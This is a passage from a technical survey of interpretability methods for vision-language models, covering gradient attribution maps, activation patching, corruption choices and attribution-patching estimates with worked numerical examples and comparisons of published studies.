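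*HiLRP* (2026) compared the two rules on image classifiers. AttnLRP kept 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP kept 0.82. For a logit of 5, the AttnLRP scores would add up to about 1.5 and the CP-LRP scores to about 4.1. On one of the classifiers, however, AttnLRP located objects better. Neither result establishes which map is more faithful. A method can preserve the total and still divide it wrongly, as in the two-hydrant example for integrated gradients. CP-LRP also cannot credit evidence for directing the model's attention. If a kerb leads the model to attend to the hydrant beside it, CP-LRP credits only the hydrant for that step.

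### LLaVA-CAM and GLIMPSE

Gradient-based methods explain a single output, but a vision-language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own logit.

Zhang, Quan and colleagues developed LLaVA-CAM in *From Redundancy to Relevance* (2024) to study how information flows through vision-language models. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) describes it as a combination of Grad-CAM and attention maps, whereas Li and colleagues describe it as Smooth Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, applied to LLaVA. *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (2025) gives formulas for an extended version. This version differentiates the answer's logit with respect to a layer's hidden states, averages the gradients over the sequence to get one weight per channel, and uses these weights to score each image token. It then combines the resulting maps from several intermediate layers.

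When gradients are averaged over the whole sequence, those at text positions affect the weights used for image positions. A channel that affects the answer at the word "hydrant" in the question can therefore highlight image patches where it has no effect on the answer.

GLIMPSE builds on the method of Chefer and colleagues and produces one map for a whole response. It runs a backward pass for every generated token. Within each layer, it gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive. It weights the layers by their depth and the size of their gradients, and adds up the relevance across them. It then averages the token maps, weighting each in proportion to the model's probability for the token multiplied by the token's average relevance to the words of the prompt. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 and prompt relevances 0.4 and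 0.2. The products are 0.36 and 0.12, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the maps over two patches are (4, 0) and (0, 8), the combined map is (3, 2).

Depth weighting matters most in GLIMPSE. Shen tested the method on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and compared its maps with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. The score is the average map value at those places, in standard deviations above the map's mean. The full method scored 1.01, but removing depth weighting lowered the score to −0.21. The original method of Chefer and colleagues also scored −0.21 with all layers, but 0.59 with only the last 12. Shen attributes this to noise that builds up from the early layers.

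With Shen's setting, each layer gets about 1.22 times the depth weight of the layer below, so the last 12 of the model's 64 layers receive 91% of the total. Yet in the LLaVA models that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues studied, image information reached the question tokens in the lower and middle layers. If Qwen2.5-VL works the same way, GLIMPSE gives little weight to the layers where the text first takes up the image evidence, unless large gradients there make up the difference. The early layers may therefore contribute more than noise, and better agreement with human gaze cannot rule this out because it measures plausibility.

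### Words, outputs and baselines

Any attribution map for a generated word can highlight parts of the image even when the model predicted the word mostly from the preceding text. After "fire", a model may write "hydrant" with near certainty whatever the image shows. The gradient with respect to the image is then small, but most software rescales a map so that its brightest patch has the value 1, so raw scores of (0.002, 0.001) and (2, 1) produce the same picture. The raw scores of integrated gradients can reveal the difference because they add up to the change in the logit between the baseline and the photograph, a property called completeness. If the logit of "hydrant" is 12 with the photograph and 11.5 with the baseline, the scores add up to only 0.5.

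The map for "hydrant" is computed with the earlier word "fire" held fixed. No gradient passes through the choice of a word, so the map may miss the image evidence that led the model to write "fire". Averaging over the response, as GLIMPSE does, can recover some of this evidence. But GLIMPSE gives more weight to words with high probabilities, including words that the model would have written without using the image. In one of Shen's examples, the model wrongly reports noodles among several dishes, and GLIMPSE gives that word little weight because the model's confidence in it was low. This makes the combined map cleaner, but less useful for finding out why the model reported noodles.

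Shen also disagrees with Li and colleagues about function words such as "is" and "of". For many such words, Li and colleagues' scores are higher when the map is blank. Shen keeps function words in the combined map, arguing that they are decisive for the words that follow and often have clear maps of their own.

Even a one-word answer leaves a choice of output. If a bright sky raises the logits of both "Yes" and "No" by 1, a map for the logit of "Yes" highlights the sky, although it has no effect on the choice between them. Differentiating the difference between the two logits removes it. When all other words are negligible, the probability p of "Yes" gives the same map on a smaller scale, since

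∂p/∂x = p·(1 − p) · ∂(y_Yes − y_No)/∂x

If the logits of "Yes" and "No" are 5 and 3, the factor p·(1 − p) is 0.105. The "Yes" logit alone is suited to finding what supports that word, while the difference between the two logits is suited to finding why the model preferred "Yes" to "No".

Integrated gradients also needs a baseline image. The usual choice is a black image, but then every black pixel scores zero because x_i − x′_i is zero, so a black tyre could never count as evidence for a car. A blank image also may not be neutral for a vision-language model. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how concrete a word is on a five-point scale, a task that does not depend on any picture. InternVL3's typical error was 0.88 without an image, 1.00 with a white image and 1.70 with random noise. Pixtral's was 1.14, 0.93 and 1.11, so the white image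 made InternVL3 worse and Pixtral better. Each baseline would give integrated gradients a different total to divide among the pixels. For their attribution maps, Jiang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the tokens, with a baseline that preserved the structure of the input.

### Memory and time

Gradient-weighted attention needs a lot of memory for long sequences, because each attention matrix has an entry for every pair of positions. The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers (*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, 2024), with 32 attention heads each. With 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, the matrices contain about 419 million weights, which take 0.84 gigabytes at two bytes each. Their gradients take another 0.84 gigabytes. If a high-resolution image made the sequence ten times as long, the weights and gradients would each take 100 times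 as much memory, or 84 gigabytes. A program can reduce peak memory by handling one layer at a time, but this requires more computation. To run AttnLRP and CP-LRP, Li and colleagues also had to replace parts of their models and switch off the cache that normally speeds up text generation.

The number of backward passes depends on the method. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, a plain gradient can cover the logits of a whole answer in one pass, but this merges the gradients for individual words. GLIMPSE needs one pass per token, or 100 for a 100-token answer, because it discards negative values for each token before combining the maps. Computing a separate integrated-gradients map for each of those tokens would take 2,000 to 30,000 passes, at 20 to 300 steps per map.

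*FastRM* (2024) avoids the backward pass by training a smaller model to approximate gradient-based relevance maps. This suits real-time use but adds a source of error, since the approximation may differ from the original map, which may itself be unfaithful.

### When Grad-CAM and CAM coincide

In a linear model with a zero baseline, input times gradient, integrated gradients and basic LRP all give w_i · x_i. Multiplying the activations by the model's weights gives the same numbers, so activation-based and gradient-based methods differ only where a model is nonlinear. The final step from hidden state to logit is linear, and Grad-CAM can reduce to CAM there.

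CAM gives position i the score w · h(i), where h(i) is the final state and w holds the answer's output weights. In the image classifiers that CAM was designed for, the output is an average over all N positions:

y = w · (1/N) · Σ h(i)

The gradient with respect to every h(i) is w/N, so the average gradient is also w/N. Grad-CAM therefore computes w · h(i) / N and sets negative scores to zero. Apart from the zeroing, this is the CAM map divided by N, and rescaling the map removes that factor. The two maps match in the same way whenever the average gradient is a positive multiple of w.

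A vision-language model computes its answer from the last position alone:

y = w · h(last)

The gradient is w at the last position and zero at every other. Grad-CAM's map now depends on which positions are averaged. If the average covers only the image positions, every channel weight is zero and the map is blank. If it covers the whole sequence, the weights are w/N and the map again matches CAM, but the weights come entirely from the last position, so the gradient has contributed no information about any part of the image.

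In their supplement, Li and colleagues argue that the two methods are equivalent because there is only a feature vector, without pooling, and the gradient depends entirely on the classifier's weights. They do not say which output they differentiate or at which positions. Their argument fits the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the state at the last position, which is w. Applying w to the states at the image positions then produces a logit-lens map.

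Gradients at the image positions need not be zero in an earlier layer, and Grad-CAM usually differs from CAM there. Li and colleagues treat the two methods as one, so they report identical scores for them. Shen's version of Grad-CAM also takes its gradients at the final layer. Poor results for Grad-CAM in either study are therefore weak evidence against gradients taken at earlier layers.

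## How do corruption and patching show that evidence was used?

An attribution map implies that changing the highlighted region would change the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the image, or by activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of the model into another. In both cases they measure how the output changes. Activation patching also shows at which layers and positions the evidence can still affect the answer.

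### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching compares three runs of the same model on the same question. The clean run uses the original photograph, which shows a hydrant. The corrupted run uses a version that lacks some of the information, for example one in which an editor has painted pavement over the hydrant. The patched run repeats the corrupted run up to a chosen layer. There, the researcher overwrites the hidden states at a set of positions S with the states saved from the clean run:

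h_patched(i) = h_clean(i) if i is in S, and h_corrupt(i) otherwise

The later layers then run normally. If the answer returns to "Yes", the copied states contained enough information to bring it back.

Let d be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and suppose that d is 2 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, define two effects from such differences:

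total effect = d_clean − d_corrupt = 2 − (−2) = 4

indirect effect = d_patched − d_corrupt = 1 − (−2) = 3

The total effect is the whole change that the corruption causes, and the indirect effect is the part that the copied states undo. The restored fraction is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, which is 0.75 here.

The restored fraction depends on how a study measures the output. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability of the correct answer, which would give 0.80 for the same three runs. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) uses perplexity, which for a one-word answer is 1 divided by the answer's probability, and this would give 0.97. Restored fractions are therefore not comparable between studies that use different measures.

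The fraction can also fall below 0 when a patch pushes the model further towards "No". The fraction becomes unreliable when the total effect is small. If the corruption changes d by only 0.1, an accidental change of 0.05 counts as restoring half. Some studies avoid this by keeping only cases where the corruption overturns a correct answer.

Patching every position at a layer restores the clean answer, whichever layer the researcher chose, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run. (DeepStack models are an exception, because their deeper layers receive further image features.) A patch can therefore show where the evidence is only if it leaves some positions unpatched.

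### Restoring and corrupting can disagree

Restoring clean states in a corrupted run tests whether those states are sufficient to recover the answer while everything else stays corrupted. Copying corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the clean states they replace are necessary for the answer.

Suppose two image tokens, a and b, both carry evidence of the hydrant. Each has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and either is enough for the model:

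d = 4·max(a, b) − 2

The clean run gives d = 2 and the corrupted run gives d = −2. Restoring token a alone in the corrupted run raises d to 2, so the restored fraction is 1 and, by this test, a accounts for the whole effect. Corrupting a alone in the clean run leaves d at 2 because b still carries the evidence, so by that measure a accounts for none of the effect.

The results reverse in a model that needs both tokens, where min replaces max. In a third arrangement, *a* passes its information to a state *b* at a later layer, and only *b* affects the answer directly. The table shows each result as a share of the total effect.

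| Arrangement | Restoring a alone | Corrupting a alone | Restoring a and b together | Sum of restoring each alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a passes information to b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If two image tokens carry the same evidence, corrupting only one may not change the model's answer, so a test that corrupts one token at a time could reject a map that correctly marks both. Corrupting both together avoids this error. Real image tokens probably include such redundancy, since Neo and colleagues overturned far more answers when they replaced an object's neighbouring tokens as well as its own.

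Liu and colleagues measured redundancy among the attention and feed-forward steps of five models by restoring these components one at a time, then in groups. The effect of restoring a group averaged 0.32 of the summed sizes of its components' individual effects, with a range of 0.07 to 0.69. This ratio would be 0.33 for three components that could each produce the full effect alone.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the components carry overlapping copies of the same evidence. But the last row of the table gives the same ratio as the first, and the components lie at different depths, so some may instead pass the evidence from one to the next. Corrupting single components in a clean run would distinguish the two cases, since the answer survives the loss of a component only if others carry copies of its evidence. Liu and colleagues instead switched off a whole group of components that supported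 correct answers. Accuracy fell to chance in every model, which would happen in either case.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested attention heads by both restoring and removing them. On 50 images, they restored one head at a time and found that only a few had large effects, mostly in layers 11–16 of LLaVA-1.5 and 16–22 of InternVL-3.5. They then removed heads in ordinary runs by setting them to zero. Removing the heads with the highest restored fractions reduced the models' ability to locate objects far more than removing the same number with fractions near zero. They describe the result as a pathway with little redundancy. The tests show that a few heads matter a great deal, but because the researchers restored each head separately, these few could still be copies of one another.

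Restoration also brings back the model's clean-run behaviour, even when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues asked models about objects absent from the image. When a model had wrongly answered "Yes" in the clean run, restoring the components that normally supported correct answers tended to push the corrupted run towards "Yes". They interpret this as a sign that language habits had redirected the components. A simpler explanation is that copying states from the clean run moves the output towards the clean run's answer. A test of a map for a wrong answer should therefore measure the logit of the model's own answer.

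### What each corruption removes

Patching can reveal only the evidence that the corruption removed, so the choice of corruption determines what the test is about.

Adding noise to all the image tokens removes the image evidence all at once. Palit and colleagues used this method in 2023 to trace BLIP, an earlier model in which a question encoder reads the image and passes the result to an answer decoder. They multiplied all 577 image vectors by random noise, asked about colours in 200 photographs and restored one state at a time. The answer recovered noticeably only when they restored states in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers or in the decoder's last three layers.

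Palit and colleagues suggest that the image might matter only at the end, or that the final layers might override earlier ones. BLIP's design may also explain the result, because its question encoder reads the image repeatedly and later layers therefore mix new noise into any state restored early on. Restoration was trivial with weak noise and impossible with strong noise, so Palit and colleagues chose a level in between, and they acknowledge that its role is unclear.

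Researchers still use noise to corrupt image evidence. Liu and colleagues added it to the image tokens at three times the tokens' standard deviation, which reduced all five models to guessing. This removes the image evidence thoroughly but produces vectors unlike those that occurred in training. A component may then appear important because it helps the model handle noise.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with a second photograph that differs in one respect. For example, a photograph of a puppy lying on grass might be paired with one of a goat lying on grass. When they tested both corruptions on BLIP, only the last feed-forward layers stood out with noise, but the middle layers stood out with image pairs. Changing only the corruption can therefore change the conclusion about where a model processes the image.

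Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the image pairs more reliable, partly because the results match those from swapping words in the question, and partly because earlier research on language models also found the middle layers important. These are reasonable arguments, but neither is independent proof, because nobody knows which layers BLIP relies on.

Image pairs keep both inputs natural, but the two photographs can have different backgrounds. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders are robust to such differences, but the SpurLens results give reason to doubt this, because models recognised objects less often outside their usual surroundings. Token positions also don't correspond between the photographs. The token that shows the puppy's head in one may show grass in the other, so copying it across would not restore the head to its place. Golovanevsky and colleagues avoided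 this problem by patching text positions, but testing an image map requires patching image positions.

Editing a single photograph keeps the positions aligned. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) outlined the region that a question asks about and used an image generator to change only that region, for example by turning a red object green. They inspected the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed other parts of the image. Such an edit removes the evidence for red and also adds evidence for green, so a restored red token has to compete with the green ones around it. A low restored fraction may reflect this competition.

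Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed the object and filled the gap with matching background. This adds no competing object, although a shadow or reflection outside the gap can remain. To exclude cases where a model guesses the object from its surroundings, they kept only images where the model named the object in the original and missed it after the removal. Of 6,403 objects, 2,248 met this condition for all three models. Some of the others failed it because a model missed the object even in the original.

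Wang and colleagues apply a similar filter, keeping only questions where the edit makes a correct answer wrong. These filters make the total effect large enough to measure, but they also guarantee that the edited region mattered. For example, they exclude a street photograph if the model still answers "Yes" after the hydrant is removed. The results therefore show how models process evidence from an object when they depend on it, but not how often they depend on it. Using such a sample to compare attribution maps would favour maps that simply highlight the object.

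### Where the image information is

Patching whole blocks of tokens shows at which layers image information moves from the image positions to the text positions. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) degraded photographs with blur, noise or low light and kept the cases that seven models answered correctly before the degradation and wrongly after it. They restored either all the image tokens or all the text tokens that follow them. At the first layer they tested, restoring the image tokens recovered 92–100% of the correct answers, and restoring the text tokens recovered 1–3%. At the last layer, the figures were 0–2% for the image tokens and 99–100% for the text tokens.

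The next table shows where the change happened on multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called MMBench. The decimals come from interpolating between layers.

| Model | Layers in the language model | Restoring text recovers half from layer | Restoring the image recovers half until layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
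| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 |

The same experiment also tests necessity. Any text before the image has the same states in the clean and degraded runs. Copying clean text states into the degraded run therefore gives the same mixture of states as copying degraded image states into the clean run, so the later layers must produce the same answer. If restoring the text states recovers an answer, that answer would also have survived corrupting the image states.

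Between the two layers in each row of the table, the image tokens and the text tokens each recover at least about half of the answers. Bhutani and colleagues call this range of layers a redundancy band because either block of tokens can be enough, as in the first row of the table for tokens a and b. But both figures are shares of a sample, so the image tokens may be enough for one photograph and the text tokens for another.

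In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied images that conflict with what a model expects, such as a blue banana. They ran each model on the blue banana, replaced its states at one layer with those from a run on a yellow banana, and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". Across 100 colour questions per model, replacing the states at all positions changed 60–84% of the answers. They take this as proof that the chosen layer affects the decision, but a patch that covers every position reproduces the run on the yellow banana, so any other layer would have given the same result.

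Their separate tests of image and text tokens are more informative. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing all positions changed 78 answers, replacing only the image tokens changed 77, and replacing only the text tokens changed 1. So replacing the image tokens alone had 99% of the full effect. This figure was 97–100% across the LLaVA models, 81% in InternVL2-8B and 70% in Qwen2-VL-7B. It was 101% in DeepSeek-Janus, where replacing the image tokens alone changed one more answer than replacing all positions.

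In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing all positions changed 82 answers, replacing only the image tokens changed 57, and replacing only the text tokens changed none. About 25 answers therefore changed only when both blocks were replaced, which resembles the model that needs both tokens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that some visual information had already moved to the text positions. In the 72-billion-parameter version, replacing the image tokens alone had the same effect as replacing all positions.

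Replacing only the last position changed 0–1% of answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that this standard technique for text models fails in vision-language models because visual information is spread over many tokens. But the result depends on the layer, because the same replacement after the final layer would always reproduce the answer from the yellow banana.

The two studies' findings about layers are hard to reconcile. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose which layers to patch by using the logit lens to find where the visible colour overtakes the expected one, which happened on average at layer 13.5 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 19.8 in Qwen2-VL-7B. If they patched near those layers, the image tokens still had most of their effect at depths where Bhutani and colleagues found that they had lost it. The type of question may partly explain this. In Gemma 4, restoring the image tokens worked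 until layer 26.4 on MMBench but only until layer 22.4 on GQA, so a layer that suits one task may be too late for another.

### When a token no longer stands for its patch

Testing a map by patching requires matching each image token to a region of the photograph. The software that draws the map matches token 200 to patch 200, but the token's vector may contain information from elsewhere, because both the image encoder and the language model mix information between positions.

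Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each token's position in the image from its vector. The classifiers succeeded in the early layers of the image encoders but mostly failed by the final ones. In the language model, the position became readable again, most clearly around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 in InternVL-3.5. The loss of position in the encoder shows that a token's vector there is a poor guide to which patch it came from, though it does not prove that the content has moved.

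Another test shuffled all the image tokens before they entered the language model. LLaVA-1.5-7B then named 62.4% of the objects, compared with 58.1% in the normal order, but its score for locating them fell from 35.3% to 1.9%. So the model needs the content of the tokens to name an object, but hardly needs their positions in the image.

Suppose restoring a road token next to the hydrant changes the answer back to "Yes". This shows that the vector at that position can affect the answer, not that the model used the road. If the corrupted photograph differs only in the hydrant's pixels, any effect of restoring the road token must come from hydrant information that reached it inside the model. With noise on every token, a researcher cannot tell whether the effect comes from information about the road or the hydrant, which is a strong reason to use local edits.

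To test a map of which pixels mattered, researchers need to change the pixels before the encoder mixes them. They can test a map of image tokens by changing the tokens where they enter the language model. Schaumlöffel and colleagues did this by replacing about 8% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens with an average vector. Naming accuracy fell from 58.1% to 19.4% when they replaced the tokens covering the object, to 44.0% when they replaced the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest, and to 56.6% when they replaced randomly chosen tokens.

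The gradient ranking was clearly better than chance, but replacing the tokens it selected did less damage than replacing those inside the object's outline. The ranking may have misplaced some tokens. It may also have selected individually influential tokens and left redundant copies of their information in place, whereas replacing the whole object removes most of those copies together. Restoring the same sets of tokens in a corrupted run would help separate these explanations, because a single copy can be enough to recover the answer.

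In deeper layers, the test may fail for every map. If restoring all 576 image tokens at layer 20 of LLaVA-1.5 does not bring the answer back, neither will restoring the 50 that a map ranks highest, even if the map correctly shows which patches the model used. The opposite problem is that activation-based maps can stay sharp in layers where this test fails. Bhutani and colleagues found that the logit lens and trained classifiers could still extract relevant information from the image tokens in layers where restoring those tokens no longer worked.

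## Can patching draw the map, and can gradients stand in for it?

Patching can produce a map as well as test one. A researcher restores each region in turn and records how the output changes. This can take hundreds of runs for a single photograph, so researchers often instead use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the patches from a gradient.

### CAAP, a map made by patching

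Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, introduced CAAP, a patching method for image classifiers. It starts with one run on the photograph and one on a blank white image. For each patch, CAAP takes the hidden states of that patch and its eight neighbours from the photograph's run. It copies them into the blank run at every layer from the first to about two thirds of the way through the network, then reads the score of the class:

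score(i) = p(class | blank run with the states of patch i and its neighbours)

If inserting the hydrant patch's states gives "fire hydrant" a probability of 0.30 and inserting a road patch's states gives it 0.02, those probabilities are the two patches' scores. CAAP counts as activation-based because it needs no backward pass. Unlike the Token Activation Map, it changes the activations and measures the effect on the answer's probability.

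CAAP measures sufficiency, so two distant patches that carry the same evidence both score highly if either is enough. If the classifier needs both patches, each scores poorly because CAAP never inserts them together.

These classifiers gather image evidence at one extra position, the class token. Izadi and colleagues give every patch its own copy of that token. Each copy can attend to the photograph's states at the nine chosen positions and to blank states everywhere else. One pass then scores all the patches and gives the same result as separate runs. In LLaVA, the question tokens also gather image evidence, so each patch would need its own copy of the whole text, which adds 36,864 positions for 576 patches and 64 text tokens. Izadi and colleagues leave extending the method to multimodal text generators as an open problem.

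CAAP was compared with ten other methods on ImageNet photographs. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area, multiplied by 100, and higher scores are better. Libra IxG+ is a variant of input times gradient, and ViT-CX is a perturbation method.

| Classifier | CAAP | Libra IxG+ | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | ViT-CX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.52 | 30.97 | 26.46 | 4.82 | 19.38 |
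| DINOv2-L/14 | 36.98 | 14.18 | 26.65 | 10.86 | 28.51 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.28 | 35.77 | 30.37 | −5.54 | 20.43 |
| ViT-L/16 | 30.75 | 19.22 | 21.40 | −11.58 | 22.79 |

All four models, including CLIP, act as image classifiers here, and none generates text. The best method that Izadi and colleagues class as attention-based scored 27.44 on CLIP-L/14. This method, which they abbreviate as TAM, dates from 2021 and is unrelated to the Token Activation Map.

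CAAP's lead over Libra IxG+ on CLIP-L/14 comes almost entirely from deletion, where its area was 34.35 against 44.27. The insertion areas were nearly equal, at 75.88 and 75.24. On DeiT3, CAAP was slightly better at deletion but worse at insertion, where its area was 64.84 against 69.49. The insertion result is surprising because CAAP itself works by inserting evidence. Redundant evidence may explain the result, since CAAP gives a high score to every patch that could support the class alone. A deletion test then removes all copies of the evidence early, while in an insertion test the second and third copies add little to the first.

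These figures come from the May 2026 revision, which also tests a smaller classifier on other image collections. CAAP led on photographs of pets (41.02, against 37.47 for the next best method) and narrowly on photographs of food. On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, it scored 20.33, behind Libra IxG+ (20.74) and RISE (23.13), which masks random parts of the image.

Izadi and colleagues chose the two-thirds cutoff after seeing how the deletion and insertion scores changed with depth, so the setting may favour CAAP on these tests. They also acknowledge that a run with nine positions from a photograph and the rest from a blank image has unusual activations. The colour or texture of the blank image made little difference to the deletion and insertion scores. Restoring neighbouring patches together mattered more, since restoring each patch alone gave the worst maps.

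### Do the influential tokens lie on the object?

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (*Where To Look?*, August 2026) used patching to study where the influential tokens in image encoders lie. They gave CLIP a photograph and a description such as "the lady with the blue shirt", added noise to the photograph and restored one token at one layer. They compared the fraction of the match score this recovered with the overlap between that token's patch and a box marking the object.

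Across 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. It stayed low at every layer, rising slightly in the later ones. For six larger models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09 under two kinds of corruption, blur and a diffusion-based method. Most of these figures are averages over six or ten runs, but SmolVLM had only one run.

Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can be causally important without lying on the object. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they measure overlap with IoU, which compares one small patch with the whole box. A patch entirely inside a box that covers 20 patches has an IoU of only 1/20, or 0.05. Their main example is a token with a restored fraction of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049, so its patch could lie entirely inside the box. The share of the patch that lies in the box would be a better measure.

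Other influential tokens in the same example did not overlap the box. But they might still carry information about the lady, because the encoder mixes information between positions. An experiment that corrupts the whole image cannot rule this out.

CAAP's result for CLIP seems opposite to that of Kumar S and colleagues, but the two are compatible. CAAP's highest-scoring point fell on the labelled object in 74.2% of images, compared with 56.3% for Grad-CAM. CAAP restores up to nine tokens over many layers, whereas Kumar S and colleagues restored one token at one layer, which may be too little to recover much of the score. The pointing game also uses only the highest-scoring point on each map, while the correlation includes all the tokens whose individual effects are close to zero. Neither result establishes how often CLIP relies on the background.

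### Estimating a patch with a gradient

Let M be the output measure, such as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Let a be the hidden state at one position in the corrupted run, and let δ be the clean state minus a. Patching that position changes the output by

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Now suppose the researcher moves the state gradually from a to a + δ. By the chain rule, the output initially changes at the rate ∇M(a) · δ, where ∇M(a) is the gradient with respect to the state. If this rate stayed constant over the whole step, it would equal the total change. Attribution patching assumes that it does:

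Δ ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∇M(a_corrupt)

For example, if the clean state is (3, 1) and the corrupted state is (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). With a gradient of (0.8, −0.4), the estimate is 2·0.8 + (−1)·(−0.4) = 2.0.

The two states come from two forward passes, and one backward pass gives the gradients at every position and layer. Patching every image token separately at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B would take 576 × 32 = 18,432 patched runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Attribution patching replaces all the patched runs with the one backward pass. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a similar reduction in passes for edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components. Patching every connection takes more passes as the number of connections grows, while the gradient estimate needs a small, fixed number.

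When applied to image tokens, attribution patching is input times gradient with the corrupted tokens as the baseline. It produces a gradient-based map in which each score predicts the effect of patching that token, and a researcher can test the prediction by running the patch.

Which experiment the gradient estimate predicts depends on where the researcher takes the gradient. The next table uses the two hydrants from earlier, a and b, which each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. It shows hydrant a's effect on the output and three ways of estimating that effect.

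| | Either is enough: y = min(1, a + b) | Both are needed: y = a·b |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect of restoring a alone | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate from the corrupted run's gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Real effect of corrupting a alone | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate from the clean run's gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate from gradients averaged over the whole path | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient from the corrupted run estimates the effect of restoring a token, and the gradient from the clean run estimates the effect of corrupting it, so two gradient maps of the same photograph can disagree and both be right. The estimates are exact here because each output changes linearly when only one hydrant changes, but in a real model they can be badly wrong.

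### How accurate the estimate is

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with real patching in two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. They changed only the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the part of each model that generates the movements. They then measured the effect on the error of the predicted movement.

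| Model | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

For GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimates closely matched the size and order of the real effects. For π0.5, neither the correlation in size nor the rank correlation was distinguishable from zero. Leaving out the reversed directions raised π0.5's rank correlation to 0.251, which was still not statistically significant. With reversed directions, the estimates at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 were close to zero or slightly positive, while the real effects were clearly negative.

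Wulff and Cangelosi report the largest disagreement in π0.5's early layers. They suggest that a gradient is less accurate there because the effect passes through more nonlinear steps before reaching the output. But for changes other than reversed directions, they found that the estimates were reasonable in the early layers and increasingly too small in the later ones. The poor fit in early layers may therefore come mainly from the reversed directions.

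The choice of output measure may also contribute. The gradient of a squared error is small when the error is small, so a linear estimate can be too low. If the error is 0.1 and a patch increases it to 0.6, the squared error rises by 0.35, but the linear estimate is 2 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.1. A difference between two logits does not have this problem. The choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation, though, because squared error worked well for GR00T N1.7.

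The comparison concerns evidence from the instruction, at selected layers rather than individual image tokens. Wulff and Cangelosi leave corrupting the images to future work. Their results show that attribution patching can fail badly in one model and work well in a similar one, but not how well it ranks the patches of a photograph.

Results from text models are also mixed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects of patching connections, and were typically about double the real effects. In π0.5 the estimates were mostly too small, so no single scaling factor would correct both. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with the coefficients used in relevance propagation, and still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. In eight text models, its estimates correlated better with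 real patching on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

### Corrections along a path

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error to the layers after the patch. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

H contains the second derivatives of the output, which describe how the gradient changes as the state moves. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

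A second backward pass gives the product Hδ, which is enough to get the second-order term without computing all of H. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score. If the estimate is 2.0 and the second-order term is −1.2, the score is 0.6 and the corrected estimate is 0.8. A score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate, so even the sign is uncertain.

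The reliability score can miss a problem if the output is flat near the corrupted state and rises only after some threshold, because both terms are then close to zero. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version reduces this risk by dividing the move from a to a + δ into K equal steps and computing a new gradient and correction at each. For smooth functions, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K², so five steps reduce the bound to a twenty-fifth. In their experiments, which all used text models, five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days per task on one GPU for models of that size.

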